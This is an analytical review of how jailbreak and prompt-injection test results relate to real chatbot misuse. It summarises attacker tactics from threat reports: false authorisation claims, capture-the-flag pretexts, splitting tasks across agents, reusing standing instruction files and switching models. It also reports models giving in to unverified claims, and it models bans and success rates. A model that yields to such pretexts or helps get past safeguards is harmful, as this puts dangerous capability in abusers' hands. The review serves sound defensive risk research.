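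These results may be weak evidence about a current commercial chatbot, which has a stronger model and better classifiers. Outside testers, including the UK and US government institutes, have examined Anthropic's deployed classifiers, which Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. None of the twelve tests penalised failed queries, although an attacker who made 800 of them on a monitored account might be banned.

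### Are these problems too vague to measure?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in "Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" that the move from images to language models has made matters worse. With images, researchers could state the problem exactly. The attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, and succeeds if the model mislabels the image. This toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, but researchers could at least agree on whether an attack had worked.

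Jailbreaks have no such definition. The attacker may write anything, and success depends on whether an answer is harmful, which even people find hard to judge. Someone who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output without learning anything. Using a language model as the judge can also make a defence look better than it is. An output filter that resembles the judge will block the same answers that the judge would have counted as harmful, so it may score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge misses.

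Good attacks are also harder to find for text than for images. An automatic method could reliably find something close to the worst case for images, but the strongest text attacks often come from people, so a designer can't assume a defence is strong because a standard program failed to break it. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, which makes it hard to repeat a test or compare two results.

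Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of average attacks but think protection against the worst case has barely improved. Another is that layers of safeguards may reduce the chance of failure enough, even without a guarantee. They agree that such systems have helped protect users but worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secretive.

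The first concession matters a great deal for estimating misuse. If most people who try to misuse a chatbot make average attempts, progress against average attacks reduces harm even while experts can still get through. Tests of defences can't measure whether most attempts are average, because that depends on how people behave.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) offers the partial counterargument that researchers hold defences to a stricter standard than attacks. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and attackers without making the system less useful. The stricter standard makes sense when a designer claims that nothing can get through, since one counterexample refutes that. It makes less sense when the designer claims only to have made attacks rarer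 or harder, because a single successful attack is only weak evidence against that claim.

### Defences that have held up

Newer results are mixed. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents that load extra instructions and tools. The researchers finished the guard and then let the original attacker adapt to it with the same budget as before. Privacy attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time without the guard and 8.3% of the time with it, after the attacker had adapted. The success rate of attacks that tampered with the agent's instructions or specifications fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

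*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that misleads attackers who learn from a model's output scores. In its designers' own tests, it held up better than two rival defences under the stronger of two defence-aware attacks. But some defences still do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) covers attacks that try to work out what data a system was trained on. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect attack, one defence brought the score of an attacker who ignored it down to 0.548, but an attacker who adapted to it reached 0.694.

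The strongest results come from defences that use fixed rules outside the model to limit what an agent may do, rather than trying to recognise attacks. An attacker who fools the model still can't make it take a forbidden action. Nasr and colleagues left out one group of these defences, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a mathematically proved limit on an agent's authority with protections that its designers could only measure. No attacker who knew about the defences broke the proved limit, but the measured protection weakened modestly.

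Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested one such system, Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, a language model that can loosen the rules during a task, but it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

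This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent ran on a small model, the researchers wrote only one defence-aware attack, and they work for a security company that builds similar tools. They suggest that disguising the attack to get past Progent may have made the agent itself less likely to follow it. The protection also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a related system called CaMeL blocked every attack when its rules were on, but it too became much less useful.

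Rules of this kind do little against chatbot misuse. They work on agents because an agent has to act, such as by sending money or deleting a file, before it does harm, and software can block that action. When someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions, the answer itself is harmful, and a safeguard has to interpret the text before blocking it.

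## How do people who misuse chatbots behave?

In August 2026, Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of the prompts attackers had given AI models while writing malware, running scams and looking for security holes. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let a model write and run programs on a user's computer, where the tools also log the user's prompts. Some attackers had accidentally exposed their logs online, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

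Talos gives no total for the attackers or conversations it studied, and the cases it describes differ greatly in size. One consists of five sessions about a bulk-email business. Another has 64 sessions by a Portuguese-speaking website tester. In a third, a model took more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking user over two sessions. For one attacker, Talos recovered only instruction files and finished tools, and no conversations.

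Talos found that most of the time, attackers told the model they were allowed to do the work, and it complied. They used no elaborate disguises or encodings. Talos concludes that safeguards offered little protection on any of the platforms, but its own cases are more mixed. Models often asked apparent novices for proof of authorisation. One refused to attack a live website for the Portuguese-speaking tester without written permission, yet in other conversations the same person got help after briefly claiming to own the server.

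Some of these claims may have been true. Security testers attack systems with the owner's permission, and Talos often couldn't tell whether a user had a client or had invented one. Talos thought at least one user was a genuine researcher, because their instructions listed exactly which systems they could test under a private bug bounty programme. A count of successful jailbreaks in these logs would therefore include some by people who were entitled to the help.

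### Open-loop, adaptive or neither?

One of the most common tactics was claiming to own a system or to have permission to attack it. This tactic is open-loop when the claim is in the attacker's first message and adaptive when it is a response to a refusal. Axios reports that attackers often overcame an initial refusal this way.

The bulk-email case shows that adapting to a model's objections can take little skill. The user wanted to email millions of old addresses to find out which still worked, and the model objected that the recipients had never signed up. When the user argued that the plan was legal, the model conceded part of the argument but kept its main objection. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to their own former members. The model dropped the objection without checking the claim and suggested an innocent explanation for evidence that contradicted it.

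Splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces is open-loop when the attacker plans the pieces in advance. It is also defence-aware, because it exploits safeguards that check each request separately. The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins, divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and gave none of them the whole plan. Talos found almost no sign of refusals in that case. Some attackers opened a new session partway through a task. This is adaptive if they did it because the old session had gone badly, though the only feedback they need is a refusal.

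Other attackers saved instructions in files that the model reads at the start of every session. A Russian-speaking fraudster used one to claim that every system they might attack was approved in advance. This part of the attack is open-loop because the model reads the same text each time before it replies. The attacker can still adapt later messages to the model's replies.

Users who persist after a refusal are adapting, but sometimes only slightly. One person with little programming knowledge asked a model for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test protection for their home network, and the model built it. When later messages made the real purpose clear, the model began to object, and the user kept insisting that the devices involved were their own virtual machines. The model continued to object, so a judge who read only its final reply would have recorded a failed attack,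 even though the user already had the basic tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

An attacker who switches to another model after a refusal fits neither the open-loop nor the adaptive equation. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then moved to a model without safeguards, which did the work. The refusal changed which model the attacker used rather than what they wrote next. This would count as a success for the safeguards in a test of the first chatbot, even though the attacker went on to copy a database with more than 1,300 users.

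Some users also reacted to the model's work for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. The bulk-email operator, for example, noticed implausible delivery figures and told the model to find out what had gone wrong. A user can therefore adapt during a task while remaining open-loop about the safeguards. Only an attacker's response to a refusal shows which kind they are, since even a long exchange may contain no refusals.

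### What people did after a refusal

Company threat reports describe several such cases. Joyce (2025), in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, describes someone who asked Google's Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined. The person then said the request was part of a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal hacking competition, and received useful information. They kept using this pretext for several weeks, including for work on phishing. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, they began later requests with a similar statement.

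This person adapted once and then used a script. A test that made the attacker search again for every request would overstate the effort involved, and a test limited to scripts written without access to Gemini might miss the pretext. Refusals also become a poor guide to the number of attempts, since someone with a working pretext may not trigger another refusal for weeks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One user in the Central African Republic was producing pro-Russian propaganda for a radio station. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that would have helped draw security forces against them, so the user attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to the political criteria in a scheme for scoring the station's staff, the user kept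 the criteria but gave them neutral names.

The same user had done most of the planning before writing any prompts, and relied on templates and standing instructions. In the wider set of influence operations Anthropic examined, some groups reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Scripts were enough for the routine work, and the user in the Central African Republic improvised only when Claude objected.

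Users may also take the work elsewhere after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort also used AI models, many of them Chinese, running on its own computers.

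OpenAI (2025) found that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests from the hackers it had caught. These hackers generally made requests that looked harmless, and probably used the answers elsewhere. In one case OpenAI describes, Russian-speaking criminals couldn't get a malicious program directly, so they asked for pieces of code that could go into one. A judge who scores each answer separately might find none of them harmful and report an attack success rate (ASR) of zero.

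These cases show that users may react to a refusal by rewording the request, breaking it up, or taking it to another model. The cases can't show how common each tactic is, because the companies and Talos selected them.

### Ordinary users and shared jailbreaks

Most people whose requests a chatbot refuses aren't running a criminal operation, and many early jailbreakers copied prompts they found online. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective had an attack success rate of 95% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had stayed online for more than 240 days. A small group did much of the development, including 28 accounts that kept improving their prompts for over 100 days. Anyone else could paste in the results, so many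 people used scripts that one person had found through adaptive search.

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) found more improvisation. They searched public chat logs for jailbreaks by people nobody had asked to test the system, and sorted the tactics into about 5,700 groups. That variety suggests that not everyone was pasting from the same few sources. Both studies cover models that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how people behave than of which tactics work now.

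Newer studies use some of the same public logs to look at what happens after a refusal, but refusals are rare in those logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found them in about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS, a large public collection of conversations with many models, and in fewer than 1% in WildChat, whose users let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Users' feedback was more often about a poor answer than about a refusal.

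The most detailed evidence on retries comes from people writing fiction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) identified 275,635 story requests in WildChat and linked those that looked like edited versions of the same prompt. When users sent a refused prompt again, they got past the refusal about 36% of the time, usually in a new conversation. That figure combines the effect of any changes in wording with the luck of another try. The success in new conversations fits the finding of He and colleagues that some models rarely recover after a refusal in the same conversation.

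Users also did most of their prompt editing across conversations. When Deshmukh and colleagues could trace a prompt to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. A researcher who studied one conversation at a time would therefore mistake one person who reads replies and tries again for many users who each send a single message. This person resembles an adaptive attacker in a test who sends one message per conversation, where the target has no record of earlier attempts.

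In the same study, 83.1% of first jailbreak prompts came at the start, so relatively few people seem to have tried something else first. Someone who already knew a jailbreak prompt would behave this way, though these users might also have learned from a refusal on another day or another service.

Fiction writers are an imperfect stand-in for people seeking dangerous information. About 43.5% of the story requests were sexually explicit or contained similar material, so many of the refusals probably concerned erotica. A writer can accept a milder story, while someone who wants working instructions may have no use for a vague answer. The logs also cover older models, up to o1-mini, whose refusals may have been easier to get around.

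Chat logs cannot reliably show how many people give up. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that a person may end a conversation because they got what they wanted or because they decided it was hopeless. The fiction writers' editing habits suggest that the person may also have opened a new chat to try again.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which 168 men and 60 women said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Judging by the reported percentages, they were about a quarter of the chatbot users in the sample. Of the 168 men, 99 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 98 wanted entertainment, and 85 wanted information it wouldn't provide. People could have more than one motive, and wanting withheld information doesn't mean wanting to hurt anyone. Attempted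 jailbreaks are evidently common enough that most of them can't come from serious criminals.

### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons. Pearl (2026) summarises the findings in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It said it notifies them when it considers a threat credible.

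The published summaries describe the chatbot's answers but not how people got them. If the users just asked, the closest test is a plain harmful request with no jailbreak, which testers usually treat as a baseline rather than an attack. If they pasted a jailbreak or argued their way past a refusal, other tests would fit better. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives reportedly told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Plain requests are more likely to succeed under such a policy, so an estimate that counts only jailbreaks may miss some misuse.

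"Hundreds" also counts only the people OpenAI noticed, some of whom may have been curious or writing a novel. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that when other companies received similar questions, it was unclear whether the users meant harm or were testing the system. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the report without knowing how many people asked and were refused.

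### Do real attackers bother to adapt?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that research on attacking machine learning doesn't reflect practice, because researchers develop sophisticated optimisation methods while actual attackers get past the same kinds of systems with simple tricks. In one of their case studies, phishing websites had evaded a commercial detector with changes as basic as blurring or cropping a company's logo. On this view, a misuse estimate based on an attacker trained over thousands of conversations applies to almost no real attackers. The Talos logs seem to support this, since the attackers relied on plain assertions.

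However, an attacker can be adaptive without being sophisticated. The bulk-email operator got past the model's objection with one unsupported claim, and Google's capture-the-flag user only had to change their story once. The argument of Apruzzese and colleagues is a reason not to assume an attacker with great skill and a huge budget, but it is compatible with assuming one who reads a refusal and tries something else.

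Simple attacks may also be common only because they work. Suppose that pasting a known pretext takes one minute and succeeds half the time, while adapting by hand takes 30 minutes and succeeds 60% of the time. If tries are independent, the average cost of a success is the cost of a try divided by its chance of success:

$$\frac{1}{0.5}=2\ \text{minutes for pasting}, \qquad \frac{30}{0.6}=50\ \text{minutes for adapting}.$$

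If pasting a pretext takes less time than adapting, a sensible attacker will paste, and the logs will show no adaptive attackers. If an update then cuts the pretext's success rate to 1%, pasting at one minute per attempt will take an average of 100 minutes per success, while adapting takes 50. Attackers who think the answer is worth 50 minutes of work will switch to adapting, and the rest will give up. Logs from before the update can't show how many attackers are in each group.

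Automation would make switching more attractive. If a program does the adapting, the attacker's 50 minutes might shrink to two or three, and people who would have given up may carry on. Criminals already automate this kind of loop against other defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with generative models to using them on an industrial scale. These examples make automated attacks on chatbot safeguards more plausible, but they don't show that criminals already use automation to get past refusals.

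Stronger safeguards may instead lead attackers to leave, as the Spanish-speaking attacker did. Their easiest remaining option could be another chatbot, a model without safeguards or a textbook. Attackers should adapt more often when only the best models can help, because the alternatives are then worse. One financially motivated attacker in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all without success. This attacker was trying to break in rather than persuade a chatbot to help, but the effort suggests that some people will work hard to get a more capable model.

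Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models that take account of the attacker's costs. This is compatible with the case for adaptive tests if testers consider both what attackers do today and what they would do after the cheap methods stop working.

### Who is missing from the evidence

Talos's sample consists of people careless enough to expose their files, and it comes from coding tools, so nearly all of it concerns hacking, fraud or other technical work. More careful attackers may behave differently. Someone asking a chatbot about poisons may also behave differently, because they have no software to debug and may need only one answer. People who gave up after the first refusal would also have left fewer logs and no finished tools to find.

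Company reports include only the misuse that companies detect and choose to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Its largest recent dataset covers 832 accounts that it found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Hackers and propagandists appear in these reports far more often than lone individuals who ask a single dangerous question.

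Persistent people are probably more likely to be caught, too. Suppose each harmful attempt has a 2% chance of being noticed by an investigator. Someone who makes 50 attempts then has about a 64% chance of being caught. If only 1% of abusers make 50 attempts and the rest make one, the persistent group will account for about 24% of those caught, and a reader of the company's report could easily overestimate how common persistence is.

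Some persistent attackers may escape this effect. A French-speaking hacktivist described by Anthropic ran a month-long campaign on stolen access keys, which mixed the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' real owners. Other users rotated accounts or went through third-party services. A ban disrupts people like these less than it would an ordinary user, and a company may count one attacker as several unrelated accounts.

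Public chat logs are more useful for studying casual users than dangerous ones. WildChat's users, for example, had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, which someone planning a serious crime would have good reason to avoid.

None of these sources gives the share of abusers who persist after a refusal. It could be small among people who are merely curious and large among professional criminals, and may change whenever a safeguard improves. The evidence does show that abusers behave in all the ways the two threat models describe, and in some ways that neither covers.

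### Types of abuser and the tests that fit them

The table groups abusers by how they behave towards the safeguards. One person can fit several rows, like the Gemini user who adapted once and then reused the same pretext for weeks. The table doesn't show how much weight to give each type in an estimate, which is a separate problem.

| Type of abuser | Feedback used | Likely budget | Closest test |
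|---|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly | None | One or a few messages | Plain harmful requests with no jailbreak |
| Pastes a shared jailbreak | None, or whether it worked | A few attempts | Published jailbreaks sent unchanged, with ASR@N for a small N |
| Rewords a refused prompt in new chats | Mainly whether the chatbot refused | A few to dozens of conversations | Adaptive attack with one message per conversation |
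| Reuses a pretext or standing instructions | Replies while developing it, then little or none | A short search, then up to hundreds of sessions | Script tuned on the target, then run unchanged on new requests |
| Argues after a refusal | Full replies | Many turns, until success, boredom or a ban | Adaptive conversation, with every reply judged |
| Splits the job into harmless-looking pieces | Little about safeguards, but answers supply the parts | Many sessions or agents | Planned series of requests, with the combined result judged |
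| Automates the search for a jailbreak | Replies, refusals and perhaps scores | Hundreds of attempts or more, possibly on several accounts | Trained or search-based attack designed against the target's safeguards |
| Moves to another model | One or more refusals | Small on each chatbot | No test of one chatbot; compare what other available models will provide |

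## How can test results be turned into an estimate of misuse risk?

An attack success rate measures how often one kind of attacker succeeds with one list of requests. Risk also depends on how many people try, how long they keep trying, and what they can do with an answer. A chatbot that fails against 40% of determined attackers may cause little harm if there are very few of them, while one that fails on only 0.5% of casual attempts may cause a lot if millions of people make them.

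Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write the risk from a model *M* as a single sum:

$$\text{Risk}(M)=\sum_{U,C,o}P(U)\cdot P(C\mid U,M)\cdot P(o\mid C,U,M)\cdot \text{Harm}(o).$$

The four factors are how common each type of user *U* is, how likely that user is to have a particular conversation *C*, how likely the model is to produce the output *o* in it, and the harm the output does. Burden and his co-authors think nobody can calculate this sum in practice. The possible users, conversations and outputs are too many to list, representative data are hard to get, and the probabilities may change over time.

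### A sum over types of abuser

The sum becomes manageable if a tester sorts abusers into a few types and runs an attack that behaves like each one. Suppose there are *n*ᵢ people of type *i*, and each has a chance *s*ᵢ of getting a harmful answer within their own budget. The expected number of people who succeed is then

$$S=\sum_i n_i\,s_i.$$

Suppose that 98% of 10,000 would-be abusers paste in a script once, which succeeds 0.5% of the time. The other 2% persist, adapt to the replies and succeed 40% of the time. The 9,800 casual users produce 49 successes and the 200 persistent ones produce 80, for a total of 129. A developer who tested only the script would expect 50 successes, and one who tested only the adaptive attacker would expect 4,000.

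| Share who persist | Successes from one scripted try | Successes from persistence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 2% | 49 | 80 | 129 |
| 10% | 45 | 400 | 445 |

If only 0.2% of abusers persist, the script-only estimate of 50 is nearly right. The two groups contribute equally when about 1.2% persist. The adaptive-only estimate is far too high in every row because it is calculated as if every abuser were as patient as the most patient ones.

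The share of persistent abusers also affects which test is worth improving. If the true adaptive success rate were 20% instead of 40%, the total would fall by 40 in the middle row but by only 4 in the top row. Since none of the evidence on real abusers gives this share, an estimate should be a range over plausible shares.

Test results sometimes need adjusting before they go into the sum. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. These testers' success rate may be a sensible upper limit for *s*ᵢ, but it is a poor estimate of the average. The paper also acknowledges that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

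### What an answer adds

A successful jailbreak does no harm if the person never acts on the answer, or could have found it in a library. To get from successes to harm, each term needs two more factors:

$$H=\sum_i n_i\,s_i\,\Delta_i\,L_i.$$

Here Δᵢ is how much the answer raises the chance that a person of type *i* causes harm, and *L*ᵢ is how severe that harm would be. If an answer raises someone's chance of carrying out an attack from 1% to 3%, Δᵢ is 0.02. If it only repeats what they already knew, Δᵢ is zero.

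These factors can matter more than the success rates. Suppose the answer adds ten times as much to a persistent person's chance of causing harm as to a casual user's, and the harm would be equally severe. Persistent people then account for 94% of the expected harm if they are 2% of abusers, and 62% if they are 0.2%. In the second case, the script-only estimate was nearly right about the number of successes, but it would miss more than half of the harm.

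Researchers have begun to estimate these quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the harm attackers would do without AI and with it, then splits the increase into changes in the attackers' efficacy, the volume of attacks and the targets. Volume matters here because a helpful chatbot may change *n*ᵢ as well as *s*ᵢ, by attracting people who would otherwise not have tried. Some estimates come from structured surveys of human experts and others from language models acting as experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a language model estimates an attacker's chance of completing each step with AI help, starting from the chance without it. The model is instructed to allow for the time people lose fixing the AI's mistakes. All such figures are judgements, and they are usually much less certain than a measured success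 rate.

Clymer and colleagues make a similar comparison based on time. Their hypothetical developer asks experts how long a novice would be willing to spend on causing large-scale harm, and how the chance of success grows with the time spent. The developer then estimates the risk without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. To test the safeguards, testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered while the developer records how long it takes. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Time spent getting around safeguards is time the novice can't spend on the rest of the project, and some novices will give up.

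This approach places abusers on a continuous range of patience instead of sorting them into a few types. It also leaves out casual users almost entirely, since Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. That makes sense for large-scale harm, which usually requires more than one answer from the chatbot, but it would be a bad model of someone who needs a single fact about a poison.

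### How bans limit persistence

Without bans, anyone who keeps trying will eventually succeed if every try has the same small chance of working. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*. After a failure without a ban, the person is back where they started. The chance *P* of ever succeeding therefore satisfies *P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*P*, and solving for *P* gives

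$$P=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}.$$

With *p* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1, the chance of success is about 17%, and the person makes 8.5 tries on average before succeeding or losing the account. When *p* is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the ratio of *p* to *b*. Making the chatbot twice as hard to jailbreak therefore lowers it by nearly the same amount as banning people twice as readily.

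In the earlier example, 25 independent tries, each with a 2% chance of success, would produce the persistent group's 40% success rate. If one failure in ten led to a ban, that rate would fall to 16%, and the expected total would fall from 129 to about 81. All of the reduction comes from the persistent group, because people who try once can be banned only after their one try has failed.

The formula assumes that *p* and *b* stay constant, that the tries are independent, that the person never gives up, and that a ban is final. The last assumption is often false. If a banned person opens a new account with probability *r*, then *b* becomes *b*(1 − *r*). Identity checks can therefore matter as much as bans, because the chance of success rises from 17% to 29% if half of banned people return after each ban, and to 67% if nine in ten do.

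Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that measures misuse and ban evasion separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. The developer sets the penalty by measuring how long a second group of testers takes to get past the identity checks. This keeps bans from interrupting the main test and treats a ban as a delay that some abusers will accept.

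An adaptive attacker can also change *p* and *b* by learning. If someone works out which messages attract attention and reduces *b* from 10% to 2%, the chance of success rises to about 50%, even if *p* stays the same. The attacker in the ten-state example did something similar by asking a harmless question before risking a harmful one.

Bans are more effective against projects that need several answers. If the person needs three answers and has to find a new jailbreak for each, with a 17% chance of finding each one before a ban, the chance of getting all three is 0.17³, or about 0.5%. But if the jailbreak that produced the first answer also works for the other two, the chance stays close to 17%.

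### Counting sessions

A company that wants *s*ᵢ for real people needs to know how often a person succeeds before giving up. Most tests count messages or requests instead. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, measured people's success directly with an online game run by the security company Lakera. Players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. They can read every reply and try as often as they like. One player's attempts at one level make up a session, which ends when the player enters the right password or stops playing.

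Pfister and colleagues propose three measures. The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers' sessions that end without success, so one minus this rate is the players' *s*ᵢ. Attacks per exploit is the average number of messages that successful attackers sent. The session completion rate is the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing, which shows how much the defence disrupts harmless use.

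In October and November 2024, more than 15,000 players sent about 280,000 messages to a version of the game that assigned models and tasks at random. The table gives the results for GPT-4 acting as a general-purpose chatbot.

| Defence | Attacker failure rate | Attacks per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 |
| Short instruction to keep the password secret | 20% | 4.7 |
| Short instruction and a check for certain words | 43% | 16.4 |
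| Short instruction and a second model that checks the exchange | 39% | 13.9 |
| Long, detailed instruction | 93% | 33.9 |
| Long instruction and both checks | 78% | 86.6 |

The last defence includes everything in the one above it, yet fewer attackers failed against it. This is because only players who had beaten all the earlier levels could try it. A failure rate depends on both the defence and the people attacking it, so a company can't apply it to a less skilled or less patient group. The number of attacks per exploit has a different bias because it leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical attacker would need.

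Failed attempts also helped to identify attackers. Pfister and colleagues took successful sessions in which none of the separate defences had blocked the final message, then ran every message in those sessions through the defences again. A rule that ended a session once the combined defence had flagged three messages would have stopped 75% of these sessions. But the players didn't know about such a limit. If they had, some might have been more careful, and others might have started a new session.

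The same rule can shut out honest users. For GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of ordinary messages and 26% of a set of harmless messages written to look suspicious, such as questions about ciphers and password security. If errors are independent, a session of ten ordinary questions has less than a 0.1% chance of collecting three false flags. If all ten questions are harmless but look suspicious, the chance is about 50%. An IT support desk would have many more users asking such questions than a recipe service, so a threshold that suits the recipe service could shut out too many of the support desk's honest users.

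Password games aren't misuse, and people who enjoy them may keep trying for more or less time than someone with a harmful aim. The models are also old. The method is still useful because the players decide how long to keep trying, whereas in most tests the researcher does.

### Bounds on randomly drawn conversations

Another way to estimate *s*ᵢ is to describe how a type of abuser chooses messages, draw conversations at random from that description, and count how many succeed. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* with a framework called C3LLM, presented at ICLR 2026. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, they prepared 100 related but less openly harmful questions.

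They then arranged each set of 100 as a graph. Every question is a point, and a line joins two questions if a standard measure of similarity in meaning puts them between 0.4 and 0.8. That range links related questions but leaves out near-duplicates. A conversation consists of five different questions from the graph, and Wang and colleagues drew conversations in four ways:

- *Random node* picks each question at random, ignoring the lines. In the main tests, each question also had a 20% chance of coming with a jailbreak text in front of it.
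- *Graph path* follows the lines, so that each question is related to the one before.
- *Graph path with a harmful ending* does the same, but the last question must be close to the harmful goal.
- *Adaptive with rejection* starts anywhere and follows the lines. If the target answers, the next question is more likely to be closer to the goal. If the target refuses, the next question is more likely to be further away.

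The first three methods are open-loop, and the fourth is adaptive. For each goal and each method, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations and counted a conversation as a success if GPT-4o judged any of its five replies catastrophic.

They turned each count into a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. The lower end is the success rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce a count at least as low 2.5% of the time. The method uses no approximation, so it works even when successes are rare. The table gives the median lower and upper ends across the goals, in percent.

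| Goals and target | Random node with jailbreaks | Graph path | Graph path, harmful ending | Adaptive with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological: Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7 | 0.1–10.6 | 1.3–16.5 | 0.5–13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.8–20.5 | 7.2–29.1 | 4.5–24.3 | 10.1–33.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2–48.8 | 11.6–35.9 | 19.5–45.7 | 14.6–40.3 |
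| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1 | 22.1–49.8 | 22.9–50.8 | 21.2–48.8 |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1 | 31.8–60.7 | 43.2–71.8 | 45.2–73.5 |
| Cybercrime: Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
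| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |

The models differed widely, with Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 doing best. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Nova's maker, Amazon, attribute Nova's results largely to its built-in filters. The jailbreak texts worked well against DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large but poorly against the safer models, so no single way of drawing conversations was the hardest test for every model.

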